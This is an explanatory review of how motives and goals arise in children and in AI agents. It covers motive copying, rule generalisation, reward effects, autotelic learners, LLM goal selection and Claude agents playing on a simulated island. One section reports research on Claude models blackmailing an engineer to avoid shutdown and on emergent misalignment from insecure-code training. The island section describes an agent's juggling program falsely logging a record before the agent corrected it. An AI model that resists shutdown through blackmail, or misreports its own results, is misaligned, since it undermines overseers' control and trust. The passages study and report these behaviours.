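Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. It needs a way to recognise a good one, so they gave it a fitness function, which scores how closely a game resembles those that people make:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \varphi(g)$$

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features of game g, such as its length, whether any of its conditions are redundant, and whether players had ever performed the actions it requires. The weights θ set how much each feature counts.

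To learn the weights, the model compared people's games with damaged copies. The researchers made 1,024 copies of each game, 100,352 in all, by deleting a random part of the program and growing a random replacement that obeyed the grammar. The result might be a valid program that makes no sense as a game. For each real game g⁺ and a set of damaged games g⁻, training reduced the quantity

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g^-_k)}}$$

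If the real game and a single damaged game have equal scores, the fraction is 1/2 and the quantity is 0.69. If the real game scores 3 points more, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the quantity falls to 0.05. Training therefore pushes the scores of real games above those of damaged ones, but the benefit of widening the gap shrinks as the gap grows.

The model also has to produce a variety of good games, so it uses MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps an archive of 2,000 slots for different types of game. One slot might be for games with a setup and two kinds of throwing. The search starts from random programs, not from people's games. At each step, it picks a game from the archive, changes part of it or combines it with another game, and scores the result. The new game goes into the archive if its slot is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. By the end, half of the 2,000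 games scored higher than the median human game.

People's games covered only 47 of the slots. Davidson and colleagues asked 100 other people to rate three kinds of game without knowing each game's source: human games, generated games from the same slots, and generated games from slots with no human example. Ratings of the first two kinds did not differ significantly on any of seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like the games were. Raters found the third kind less human-like and less fun than either, and harder to understand.

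In one of those weaker games, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin. Each part would make sense in some game, but the parts don't make sense together. The model seems to have learned the parts of people's games better than how those parts serve a common purpose.

The good result for generated games also needs some caution. Raters agreed only weakly, so small differences are hard to detect. They also tended to find games with higher fitness scores more fun but less creative, probably because the function favours games typical of the 98 examples over less typical play, such as a child putting the stickers back for another lap.

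The model has no motivation for making games, and it never plays the ones it makes. By contrast, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that invented needless rules for themselves when they had no task. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding terms for curiosity, empowerment or learning progress to the fitness function and comparing how artificial agents behave when they pursue these objectives. They also expect some goals to be hard to express as programs, since it is not obvious what program would score a goal like doing well in school. Catching a pretend monster in the kitchen is similarly hard to score, because only the child knows whether she has caught it.

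## Where motives come from and how children widen or narrow them

A child who invents a pointless game wants something that nobody asked her to want. A motive here is a specification of something to bring about, keep or prevent, which can steer behaviour. In one account, from reinforcement learning, a learner comes to want whatever she expects to bring reward, and the reward may include the learning itself. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, argued that this account leaves out a simpler possibility, which he called architecture-based motivation. A mechanism in the child may just produce the motive, much as a reflex produces a blink, without any estimate of what she will get out of it.

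Evolution may have kept such a mechanism because it helped the child's ancestors, but the child need not know about that benefit or expect to gain anything from it.

### A motive without an expected reward

A minimal design of this kind needs only a few parts:

1. The agent perceives a process, such as a hand knocking over a tower.
2. It stores a description of the process as a belief.
3. A copying mechanism takes a stored belief, sometimes changes part of it, and puts the copy in a separate store of desires.
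4. A selector picks one desire, perhaps the newest or one at random.
5. A planner looks for actions that would make the description true, and the agent tries them.

No step calculates a payoff. The same description works as a belief in one store and as a desire in the other because different mechanisms process it.

Suppose a girl watches her brother knock down a tower of blocks. Her belief records who did what, to which object and in what circumstances, and the copying mechanism can change any of these parts:

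| Change to the copy | What she now wants | What she may learn by trying |
|---|---|---|
| She replaces her brother | To knock a tower down herself | How hard to push |
| The process runs backwards | To put the blocks back up | Which blocks will balance |
| Cups replace blocks | To knock down a stack of cups | That cups roll and blocks don't |
| A condition is added | To knock down towers only when the blocks are hers | Whose blocks are whose |
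| The outcome becomes one to prevent | To stop him doing it again | How to guard a tower |

She was not trying to learn any of the things in the last column. Learning is a side effect of acting on the motive, so the agent does not have to measure its own progress, but it may spend a long time on something it has already mastered or can never master. A child walking a fifth lap of a spiral to fetch stickers looks more like this agent than like one that maximises learning progress.

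Choosing among the copies is difficult. If a belief has four parts and the child knows ten alternatives for each, a single event yields 10,000 possible motives, most of which will be useless or impossible. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues' game generator sometimes combined sensible parts into games that made little sense. The child's motives are also limited to the concepts she has at the time, so some will become outdated as her concepts change.

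Other people's motives could help with this choice, since each has seemed worth pursuing to at least one person. Sloman conjectured that growing children copy other people's motives, then extend them to more situations, restrict them to fewer, or oppose them. In the example, the cups extend the brother's motive, the condition about ownership restricts it, and guarding the tower opposes it. Sloman did not test this conjecture, but developmental psychologists have run experiments that bear on most of its parts.

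### Copying what someone was trying to do

A child has to identify a motive before copying it, and a movement alone may not reveal it. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do five things, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell. Given the objects, these infants completed about four of the five actions on average, as many as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants in the comparison groups completed about one. In a second experiment, infants watched either a person or a machine with pincers make the same slipping movements on the dumbbell. They were six times as likely to pull it apart after watching the person.

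The infants seem to have copied the goal rather than the movement. But Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) found that infants did about as well when an adult only drew attention to the relevant parts of the objects. A failed attempt may show a child what an object can do, and she may then do it for her own reasons. The result with the machine makes this less likely to be the full explanation, although infants may learn less from a strange device.

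In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király had an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. Others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The researchers reasoned that the adult must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were full.

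Other explanations assume less understanding on the infants' part. Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that an infant has to put her own hands on the table to lean forward, so the hands-free demonstration was easier to match with her own body. Beisert and colleagues (2012) found that the difference disappeared once infants had got used to the blanket, which suggests that it had distracted them. Meltzoff's experiment gives better evidence than the blanket experiment that infants pick up goals.

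Older children often copy actions that serve no purpose. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children of 3 and 4 how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent and the steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil trained preschoolers to spot unnecessary actions and told them to leave these out, but the children still copied them.

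Lyons and colleagues took this to mean that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. Kenward (2012) found evidence for a different explanation. Preschoolers protested when a puppet skipped a useless step, as if it had broken a rule, so they may have acquired a second motive, to do the thing properly, as well as the motive to open the box. This would fit Sloman's conjecture well, since nobody had offered the children anything for the extra steps, though they may still have wanted the adult's approval.

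### Trying harder at something else

Children can also learn from an adult how hard to try, and apply that to a different goal. In *Infants make more attempts to achieve a goal when they see adults persist*, Leonard, Lee and Schulz (2017) had 15-month-olds watch an adult get a toy out of a container and a keyring off a clip. One group saw her struggle before succeeding each time, while another saw her succeed easily and repeatedly. The infants then received a different toy, with a large button that looked as if it should play music but did nothing.

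Infants who had seen the adult struggle pressed the button nearly twice as often as those who had seen her succeed easily. They did not play with the toy for longer overall, so they were not just more excited by it. The result held up in a preregistered second experiment. The new toy needed a different action, which means the infants had not copied a movement. They had no interest in the adult's keyring, so they extended something closer to a belief that effort pays off than to her own motive.

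This kind of extension has sensible limits. Leonard and Schulz's *If at First You Don't Succeed* reports that preschoolers persisted more after watching an adult persist, but only if the adult reached her goal. The Society for Research in Child Development's *Study* announced a later experiment with 520 children aged 4 and 5, which likewise found that children did not persist long at tasks that adults had failed. When the adults succeeded, children persisted longer if the adults let them see the hard work and talked about its value.

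A reward-based account of motivation can easily explain all this. The adult's success raises the child's estimate of her own chances, so she expects more from her effort and tries harder. The persistence experiments are good evidence that children carry something from one task to another, but they do not support Sloman's criticism of the reward-based view.

### How far a rule reaches

An adult who says "don't do that" rarely explains whom the rule covers or what else it forbids. The child has to decide for herself, and if she gets it wrong, her motive will be too narrow or too wide.

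Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that people settle this with the size principle. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer cases is more probable, and its advantage grows with every example. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who secretly picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than 5. This would happen 11% of the time with a six-sided die and 0.02% of the time with a ten-sided die, so the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely if both were equally likely at the start.

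Nichols and colleagues applied this to the difference between doing something and letting it happen. Suppose a learner hears that someone broke a rule by putting a toy on a shelf. A narrow rule forbids only putting toys there, while a wide one also forbids leaving a toy there after someone else has put it on the shelf. Adult participants extended the rule to new actions, but they extended it to failures to act only if the examples had included some, according to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the experiments.

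The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because participants drew the narrow conclusion from a single example. If actions make up half of what the wide rule would forbid, one example makes the narrow rule only twice as likely as the wide one, a probability of 67%. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to forbid actions because most of the rules they already know do. The expectation would then be learned rather than innate.

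Children's own judgements are less narrow. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, told 120 children aged 5 to 8 about an island where two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The experimenter pointed to four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said of each, "This is against the rule." The children then judged whether ribbons were against the rule for a member of the other group and for a visitor. The rule-breakers' group made up 20% of the island for some children and 80% for others.

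If the rule covered everybody and the examples were chosen at random, the chance that all four would come from the 20% group is

$$0.2^4 = \frac{1}{625}$$

compared with 0.8⁴, or 41%, for the larger group. Four examples from the minority should therefore persuade a learner that the rule is only for that group, while four from the majority should leave her fairly unsure. The table shows how often people limited the rule to the group they had seen breaking it, out of the trials with an interpretable answer. The adults come from a separate experiment with 480 people.

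| Age | Examples from the 20% group | Examples from the 80% group |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 4 of 47 trials | 7 of 45 |
| 7–8 | 17 of 51 | 8 of 45 |
| Adults | 119 of 222 | 93 of 217 |

The older children and the adults shifted in the predicted direction. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone, whichever group the examples came from. They were somewhat more sensitive to the evidence when they stated the rule in their own words.

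Adults and children both applied the rule more widely than the formula recommends. A learner with no initial preference between the two hypotheses would extend the rule to the other group 0.2% of the time after examples from the minority and 29% of the time after examples from the majority. Adults did so 28% and 48% of the time, and children 52% and 55%. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules.

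That bias alone does not fit the results, because a learner would have to begin 99.6% sure that the rule was for everyone to reach the adults' 28%, but only 69% sure to reach 48%. People probably also gave four examples less weight than the formula does, or answered partly at random. On 52 of the 240 trials, children did not even apply the rule to another ribbon-wearer from the group they had just seen breaking it.

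The formula also assumes that examples are a fair sample of the cases a rule covers, but in ordinary life they often are not. A parent who tells only her own children not to run into the road gives them no reason to think that other children are allowed to.

People therefore seem to narrow a rule in some ways and not others. Adults assume a rule covers actions and not failures to act, while young children assume it covers everyone. Both assumptions fit the idea that learners bring expectations from rules they already know, but nobody has shown where the young children's expectation comes from or why it weakens by age 7.

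*Learning social rules* objects that examples are the wrong guide for moral rules. A person who asks what a rule is for can extend it to any case where the same purpose applies, and can also see where the rule ought to change. A child who knows that the ribbon rule exists because ribbons catch in machinery can work out that it covers scarves and need not apply on the beach. May adds that people can also widen a rule by noticing an inconsistency. Without being given new examples of rule-breaking, many Americans came to accept gay people generally after a child or friend came out, because they could not easily respect one such relationship and condemn the rest.

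Opposition is the part of Sloman's conjecture with the least evidence. Toddlers defy their parents, but a child who refuses to tidy up may only want to keep playing, rather than want the room to be untidy.

### When a reward weakens a motive

If a motive were simply an expected reward, adding another reward should strengthen it. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining children's intrinsic interest with extrinsic reward*, tested this with 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. One group agreed to draw in order to win a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing:

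| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected the certificate | 8.6% |
| Received it as a surprise | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The surprise group got the same prize, so the harm came from drawing in order to get the prize, not from the prize itself. Lepper and colleagues suggested that children explain their own behaviour to themselves, and that a child who has drawn for a certificate concludes that she doesn't much care for drawing.

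Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found a similar effect on helping, in children too young to reason about themselves in such detail. They gave 20-month-olds a toy, praise or nothing for picking up objects that an adult had dropped. Once the toys and praise stopped, children who had received toys helped about half the time, and those who had received nothing helped nearly 90% of the time. Praise made little difference. Each group had only about a dozen children, but Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) later found that rewards also reduced 3-year-olds' willingness to share.

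Psychologists argued for decades about how general this is. Cameron and Pierce (1994) pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, but Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 and concluded that they do. In the 1999 review, rewards for taking part lowered the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.40 standard deviations, and material rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students. The two sides disagreed less about the case Lepper and colleagues studied, since Cameron and Pierce also found a negative effect when people expected a material reward simply for doing a task. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) found that rewards can increase interest in tasks that people initially find dull.

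Critics from the behaviourist tradition explain the experiments differently. A child who has earned prizes for drawing may be disappointed when they stop, and drawing without a prize may seem worse by contrast. This explanation doesn't require a motive of Sloman's kind. The experiments are evidence against the simple idea that rewards add up, but a more careful reward theory can account for them.

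### Can any motive be redescribed as a search for reward?

A defender of reward can go further and argue that Sloman's account still contains a hidden reward. On this view, the girl would not knock over a tower unless she found something rewarding about it. If she gets no prize or information, the reward is fun, and if she doesn't look as if she is having fun, the reward is relief from an urge.

It is always possible to find a reward like this. For any policy π, which picks the action π(s) in situation s, define the reward for taking action a as

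$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any policy earns the highest possible reward if the reward is defined as doing whatever that policy does. In the same way, a stone rolling downhill maximises a reward for rolling downhill. Because this description fits every possible behaviour, we can't use it to learn what produced a particular one.

Sloman could reply that his argument is about the mechanism. An engineer can build the five-step agent and find nothing in its program that stores or compares rewards. The child may well be pleased when the tower falls, but that may be because she got what she wanted. The philosopher Joseph Butler made much the same point in 1726, when he argued that people could not take pleasure in satisfying a desire they did not already have.

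This reply answers the redescription, but a better version of the objection remains. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not calculate any expected reward when it acts either, because rewards already shaped it during training. Years of smiles and attention could have shaped a child's habit of copying what she sees in a similar way. The clearest difference is that a standard reinforcement learning system stops improving if engineers switch off its reward signal, whereas Sloman's agent goes on producing motives and learning from the results.

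Nobody can run that test on a child, but researchers can change how much a child wants a reward. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) taught children aged 1 to 4 to touch pictures on a screen to play different cartoon clips, then showed them one clip until they were tired of it. The older children touched that clip's picture less often afterwards, but the youngest, who were under about 2, did not. The youngest children's actions evidently did not depend on how much they currently wanted the clip. But they may have been acting from a habit formed by earlier rewards, so the result does not prove Sloman's mechanism. His argument establishes that motives can arise without expected reward, but it is still unknown how many of a child's motives do.

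### An analogy with AI models

AI developers also need to know how widely a trained motive will generalise beyond the situations used in training. The comparison with children is only an analogy, because a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about human rules before developers train its behaviour, and because it may behave well on a test without having anything like a child's motive. But developers can vary the behavioural training while keeping everything else the same, which psychologists can rarely do with children.

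*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

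They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but the model improved as much as it had with 28 times as much training text about its own temptations. It also did better on a broader audit. That resembles a child who has learned what a rule is for. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

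A stated purpose can also keep bad behaviour from spreading. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. It did not do this when the users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class.

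However, teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour does not always make it behave well in situations unlike those in its training documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. The documents explained why each AI had rejected the alternative. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but they did not differ consistently in more realistic conversations, or on average when they worked as agents. OpenAI left out safety training afterwards to isolate the effect of the documents, while Kutasov and colleagues found that their documents worked well in combination with such training. The two teams also used different models and texts, so it is not yet clear which of these differences determined how widely the training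 affected behaviour.

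## Machines that choose their own goals

Sloman's five-step agent has to choose among very many possible motives, and its selector takes the newest or picks one at random. AI researchers have built learners that face the same choice and often base it on their learning progress. The researchers call these learners autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", because they generate, select and practise their own goals.

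*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework for these agents. The policy must take a goal as an input, so that the same agent can act differently for different goals. The goals must also come from the agent itself. Tinker and colleagues' simulated robots were curious, but a voice gave them every command, so they were not autotelic.

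### The loop

A robot arm with a pile of blocks could work like this:

1. Represent goals. The robot needs a format for goals and a test for each one. The goal might be the phrase "stack three blocks", and the test checks whether three blocks are resting on top of each other.
2. Generate a goal. The robot might change the number in a goal it already has, or put known words together in a new way.
3. Select one goal to practise now.
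4. Attempt it. The policy picks each action from the current state and the goal.
5. Score the attempt with the goal's own test, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
6. Update the policy, along with the record of how often the robot reaches this goal.
7. Reuse the attempt for other goals. If the robot tried to stack three blocks and managed two, it failed at one goal but showed how to reach another. It can score the same attempt again as a success at stacking two.

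The last step matters most early on, when the robot fails at nearly everything and a score of 0 gives it little to learn from. Suppose it stacks three blocks once in 100 attempts but stacks two in 40 of the others. Scoring those 40 attempts again, with two blocks as the goal, gives it 40 more successes to learn from without any new attempts. The voice that named whatever Tinker's robots had done gave them similar information.

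Colas and colleagues treat how a system chooses goals as largely separate from how it learns to reach them, so engineers can add this loop to an ordinary reinforcement learning system. They can also build only part of the loop. For example, Davidson and colleagues' game generator represents and generates goals but does not try to reach them.

Many recent systems express goals in language. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) gives two reasons for this: sentences can be abstract, and an agent can recombine their parts into new goals. Language also helps when agents share a world. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes two agents that exchange messages to coordinate the goals they choose.

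Goals can also be expressed as numbers rather than sentences. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier and colleagues (2022) had a physical humanoid robot choose among goals described by several hundred numbers, some of them distractions. Without being given a target, the robot learned simple skills that helped it learn harder ones, such as using one tool to work another.

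### Selecting by learning progress

Suppose the robot has three goals and has measured its success rate on each in two successive periods. It could then divide its practice in proportion to the change:

| Goal | Earlier success | Later success | Change | Share of practice | Share if one choice in five is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% |
| Stack three blocks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% | 83% |
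| Stack six blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7% |

A robot that chooses goals by learning progress practises the tasks at which it is improving most. If it can already stack two blocks, is getting better at stacking three, and always fails at six, it will practise stacking three. It would keep stacking two if it preferred goals it could already reach, and would keep trying six if it preferred goals at which it failed.

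Designers usually count a fall in success the same as an equal rise, so that the robot goes back to a skill it is losing. If practice with three blocks lowered its success at stacking two from 0.96 to 0.70, the change would count as 0.26 and stacking two blocks would go to the top of the list.

The drawback is that lucky and unlucky periods no longer cancel out. If a goal depended on a coin toss and the robot tried it 20 times in each period, the two measured success rates would differ by about 0.13 on average, so the robot would keep returning to that goal.

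The robot must still choose some goals at random, because a goal on which it makes no progress may only be too hard for now. Once it can stack four and five blocks, it may be able to learn to stack six, but only if it practices that goal. At the start of training, the robot succeeds at nothing, so it shows no progress on any goal.

### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

Counting successes works for three goals but not for the 25,000 that Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave an agent in *MAGELLAN*. The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a simple world described entirely in text, where it reads a list of the objects present and an instruction such as "grow lion". To grow a lion, it needs a herbivore to feed it, and to raise the herbivore, it needs water to grow plants. About 20,000 of the goals were impossible because something they required was missing. Of the rest, 4,000 involved picking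 something up, 800 growing a plant, 175 raising a herbivore and 25 raising a carnivore.

The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, which would have been 20 per goal if it had spread them evenly. An agent choosing goals at random would attempt a carnivore goal about once in 1,000 episodes.

MAGELLAN estimates the agent's progress without counting successes for each goal separately. The agent is a small language model, and a second copy of that model reads a goal g and predicts C(g), the probability that the agent will reach it. The second copy learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps older versions of the predictor, and it calculates progress as

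$$|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

When the agent succeeds at one goal, the predictor also raises its estimate for goals it represents similarly, including untried ones. The agent chose all its goals at random at first, and the random share gradually fell to 20%.

Gaven and colleagues compared this with an agent that counted successes for each goal, one that counted them for groups of goals defined by experts, and one that chose at random. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that brought the agent to at least 90% success on every type of possible goal. The researchers also tested how far each method's predictions were from the agent's actual success rate on goals it had never seen:

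| New goals | MAGELLAN | Separate counts | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Raise a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Raise a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The 0.00 is misleading. Separate counts always predict failure on a new goal, and that prediction was correct here only because the agent that used them never learned to raise carnivores.

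The method worked poorly when the researchers kept the language model's initial representation of how similar the goals were fixed. When it could change, the model rearranged the goals during training according to what the agent could do, moving the impossible ones away from the rest and even grouping them by what made them impossible.

The agent with expert groups still learned faster. Its groups put all the impossible goals together, so it could dismiss them at once, whereas four in five of MAGELLAN's random choices were impossible goals. MAGELLAN's predictions were most useful when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through the agent's learning to raise carnivores. The agent treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and carried on. The predictions didn't help it choose its next goal when it was making no progress on any of them.

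Gaven and colleagues advise against applying these results to real-world learning, because they used a small model in a tightly controlled environment. They also wrote the goals and the tests for success, so the agent chose among existing goals rather than generating its own.

### Turning mastered goals into skills

Choosing good goals doesn't help an agent much if each new goal takes longer to learn than the last. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, a player who wants a stone pickaxe must first collect wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine some stone. An agent that has to learn the whole sequence one small movement at a time will rarely succeed, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from.

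*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two policies. A language model plans a series of smaller goals, and a much smaller network carries them out, movement by movement. When the pair reaches a goal, the small network trains on the complete record of movements, so it gradually learns to reach that goal directly. The language model can then use that goal as a single step in a longer plan. Carta and colleagues call this compiling a skill and compare it to the way people come to do a practised movement without thinking through its parts.

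The planner should not rely on skills that the small network hasn't mastered. A predictor like MAGELLAN's therefore estimates how likely each skill is to work in the current situation, and the system offers the skill to the planner with that probability, subject to a minimum. If the minimum were 5%, a skill that works 92% of the time would appear among the options 92% of the time, and one that never works would appear 5% of the time. Without the minimum, the planner would never call on a weak skill, and the small network would never get the practice to improve it.

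The researchers trained HERAKLES on 17 goals for 250,000 steps and compared it with three other systems. One was a language model that chose every movement itself. BOSS used a fixed language model to chain together skills from a library that started with demonstrations, and FuN passed subgoals between its two levels in a learned code instead of words. The table shows success rates on two goals from training and two new ones:

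| Goal | HERAKLES | Language model alone | BOSS | FuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 92% | 80% | 88% | 73% |
| Collect four pieces of wood (new) | 91% | 7% | 55% | 8% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe (trained) | 47% | 75% | 37% | 11% |
| Make a wooden sword (new) | 40% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

HERAKLES was best at reusing what it had learned. The language model alone was much better at making the pickaxe but could not adapt to the sword, which needs the same preparation and a different last step. HERAKLES's lead over BOSS on the sword could easily be due to chance, because HERAKLES's results varied widely across only five training runs. The other systems learned faster at first but stalled after the easy goals. The hardest skill BOSS added to its library was placing a table, while HERAKLES got as far as making the stone pickaxe.

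MAGELLAN chose which goal to practise, and the researchers again supplied the goals.

### Which goals do language models choose?

Some engineers use a language model to suggest goals for a learning agent, on the theory that the model has learned what people find interesting from their writing. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* by giving five models a game that 175 people had already played.

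The player is an apprentice alchemist who can try to brew any of six potions. Each needs either two or four ingredients in the right order, and some recipes contain parts of others. A random guess is right 1 time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and 1 time in 24 for a four-ingredient one. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns. On each turn, the player chooses a potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. The player then takes a surprise test on all six potions. Players received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

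In an earlier paper on the same human data, Molinaro, Colas and others (2024) argued that people's choices partly followed latent learning progress, which is progress that has not yet improved their results. Trying a wrong recipe for a potion rules out one possibility, so a player can get closer to the right one while her success rate stays at zero. An agent that measures progress only by successes can't detect this progress.

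Each model played 50 times. The table gives averages:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
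| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Entropy is 0 if a player always chooses the same potion and 1.79 if she chooses all six equally often. People usually worked out the recipes gradually, then cycled through the potions as if rehearsing the recipes. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and repeated it for the rest of the game. It therefore succeeded on most turns but did badly in the test, where a player who knows one recipe out of six scores about 17%.

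Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually without finding the recipe. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, its success during free choice rose to 45%, so the wording seems to have been part of the problem. Even Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people, did not choose as people did.

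Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. On average, it repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as they did. But nearly all its runs ended with a perfect test score, whereas people's scores varied widely. People also tended to test ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which meant they didn't have to remember every failed recipe. They did this 13 times on average, while no model averaged more than 4.

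The models may have assumed their job was to brew potions successfully, which would make repeating a known recipe sensible. Molinaro and colleagues told two of the models to act as human participants and described the students' situation to them, but this made little difference. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step narrowed its choices even further. It succeeded on 99% of its turns, and its entropy fell to 0.04.

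These models are no longer the newest, and GPT-5 ran on its lowest reasoning setting in the main experiment. But the researchers also had GPT-5.4 play the on-screen version that people used, and reached the same conclusions. The result is a good reason not to assume that language models choose goals as people do. It doesn't show that people's choices are better, since Gemini learned more recipes than people did.

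### Thirty hours on an island

The potion game offered only six goals and showed the player whether each attempt had succeeded. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos and colleagues gave the AI coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island, with no goals or scores. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text description of where everything was and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

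Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours on the island, starting from identical conditions. Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its conversation, but it kept a folder of its own notes, including one file on what had happened and another on what it had learned.

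The agents built towers, climbed platforms, made pictures with the cubes and ran experiments. One accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart from cubes as a memorial. Hours later, after a reset had brought the ring back, the same agent used it as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Another agent never climbed anything and spent nearly every hour making a new picture on the ground, such as a butterfly or a sailboat.

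Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, drawn from classic accounts of play in people and animals:

- Needless rules. One agent put eight cubes in a ring and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- Repetition with variation. The same agent began with throwing and catching a cube, then added greater heights and more objects until it was juggling.
- Make-believe. An agent laid out a clock face and, when it was four o'clock in the real world, went to stand where the hour hand should be.
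- Activity for its own sake, with goals that the agent could change or drop.

Their main example of the last sign is a juggling record. An agent wrote a program to juggle two cubes and reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. It then realised that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record, made the program wait for the cubes to fall, and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. By then it had already noted the false success and built a monument to it, which shows a danger in letting an agent score its own attempts.

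A language model searched the logs for these signs and found 495 episodes in the thirteen runs, or about 38 per agent. The researchers required each episode to include action on the island and told the model that finding nothing was acceptable. But they defined the signs by outward behaviour, and they say they cannot tell whether the agents enjoyed anything. The fourth sign is especially hard to judge from outside. The agents received no reward on the island, but rewards had already shaped the model behind them during its training.

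### What the agents learned

To test whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with thirteen new ones that ran the same model with empty notes.

| Task | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-cube towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; most was 6 |
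| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers. To build more, an agent had to discover the researchers' hidden rule that throwing the island's rock hard enough creates new cubes.

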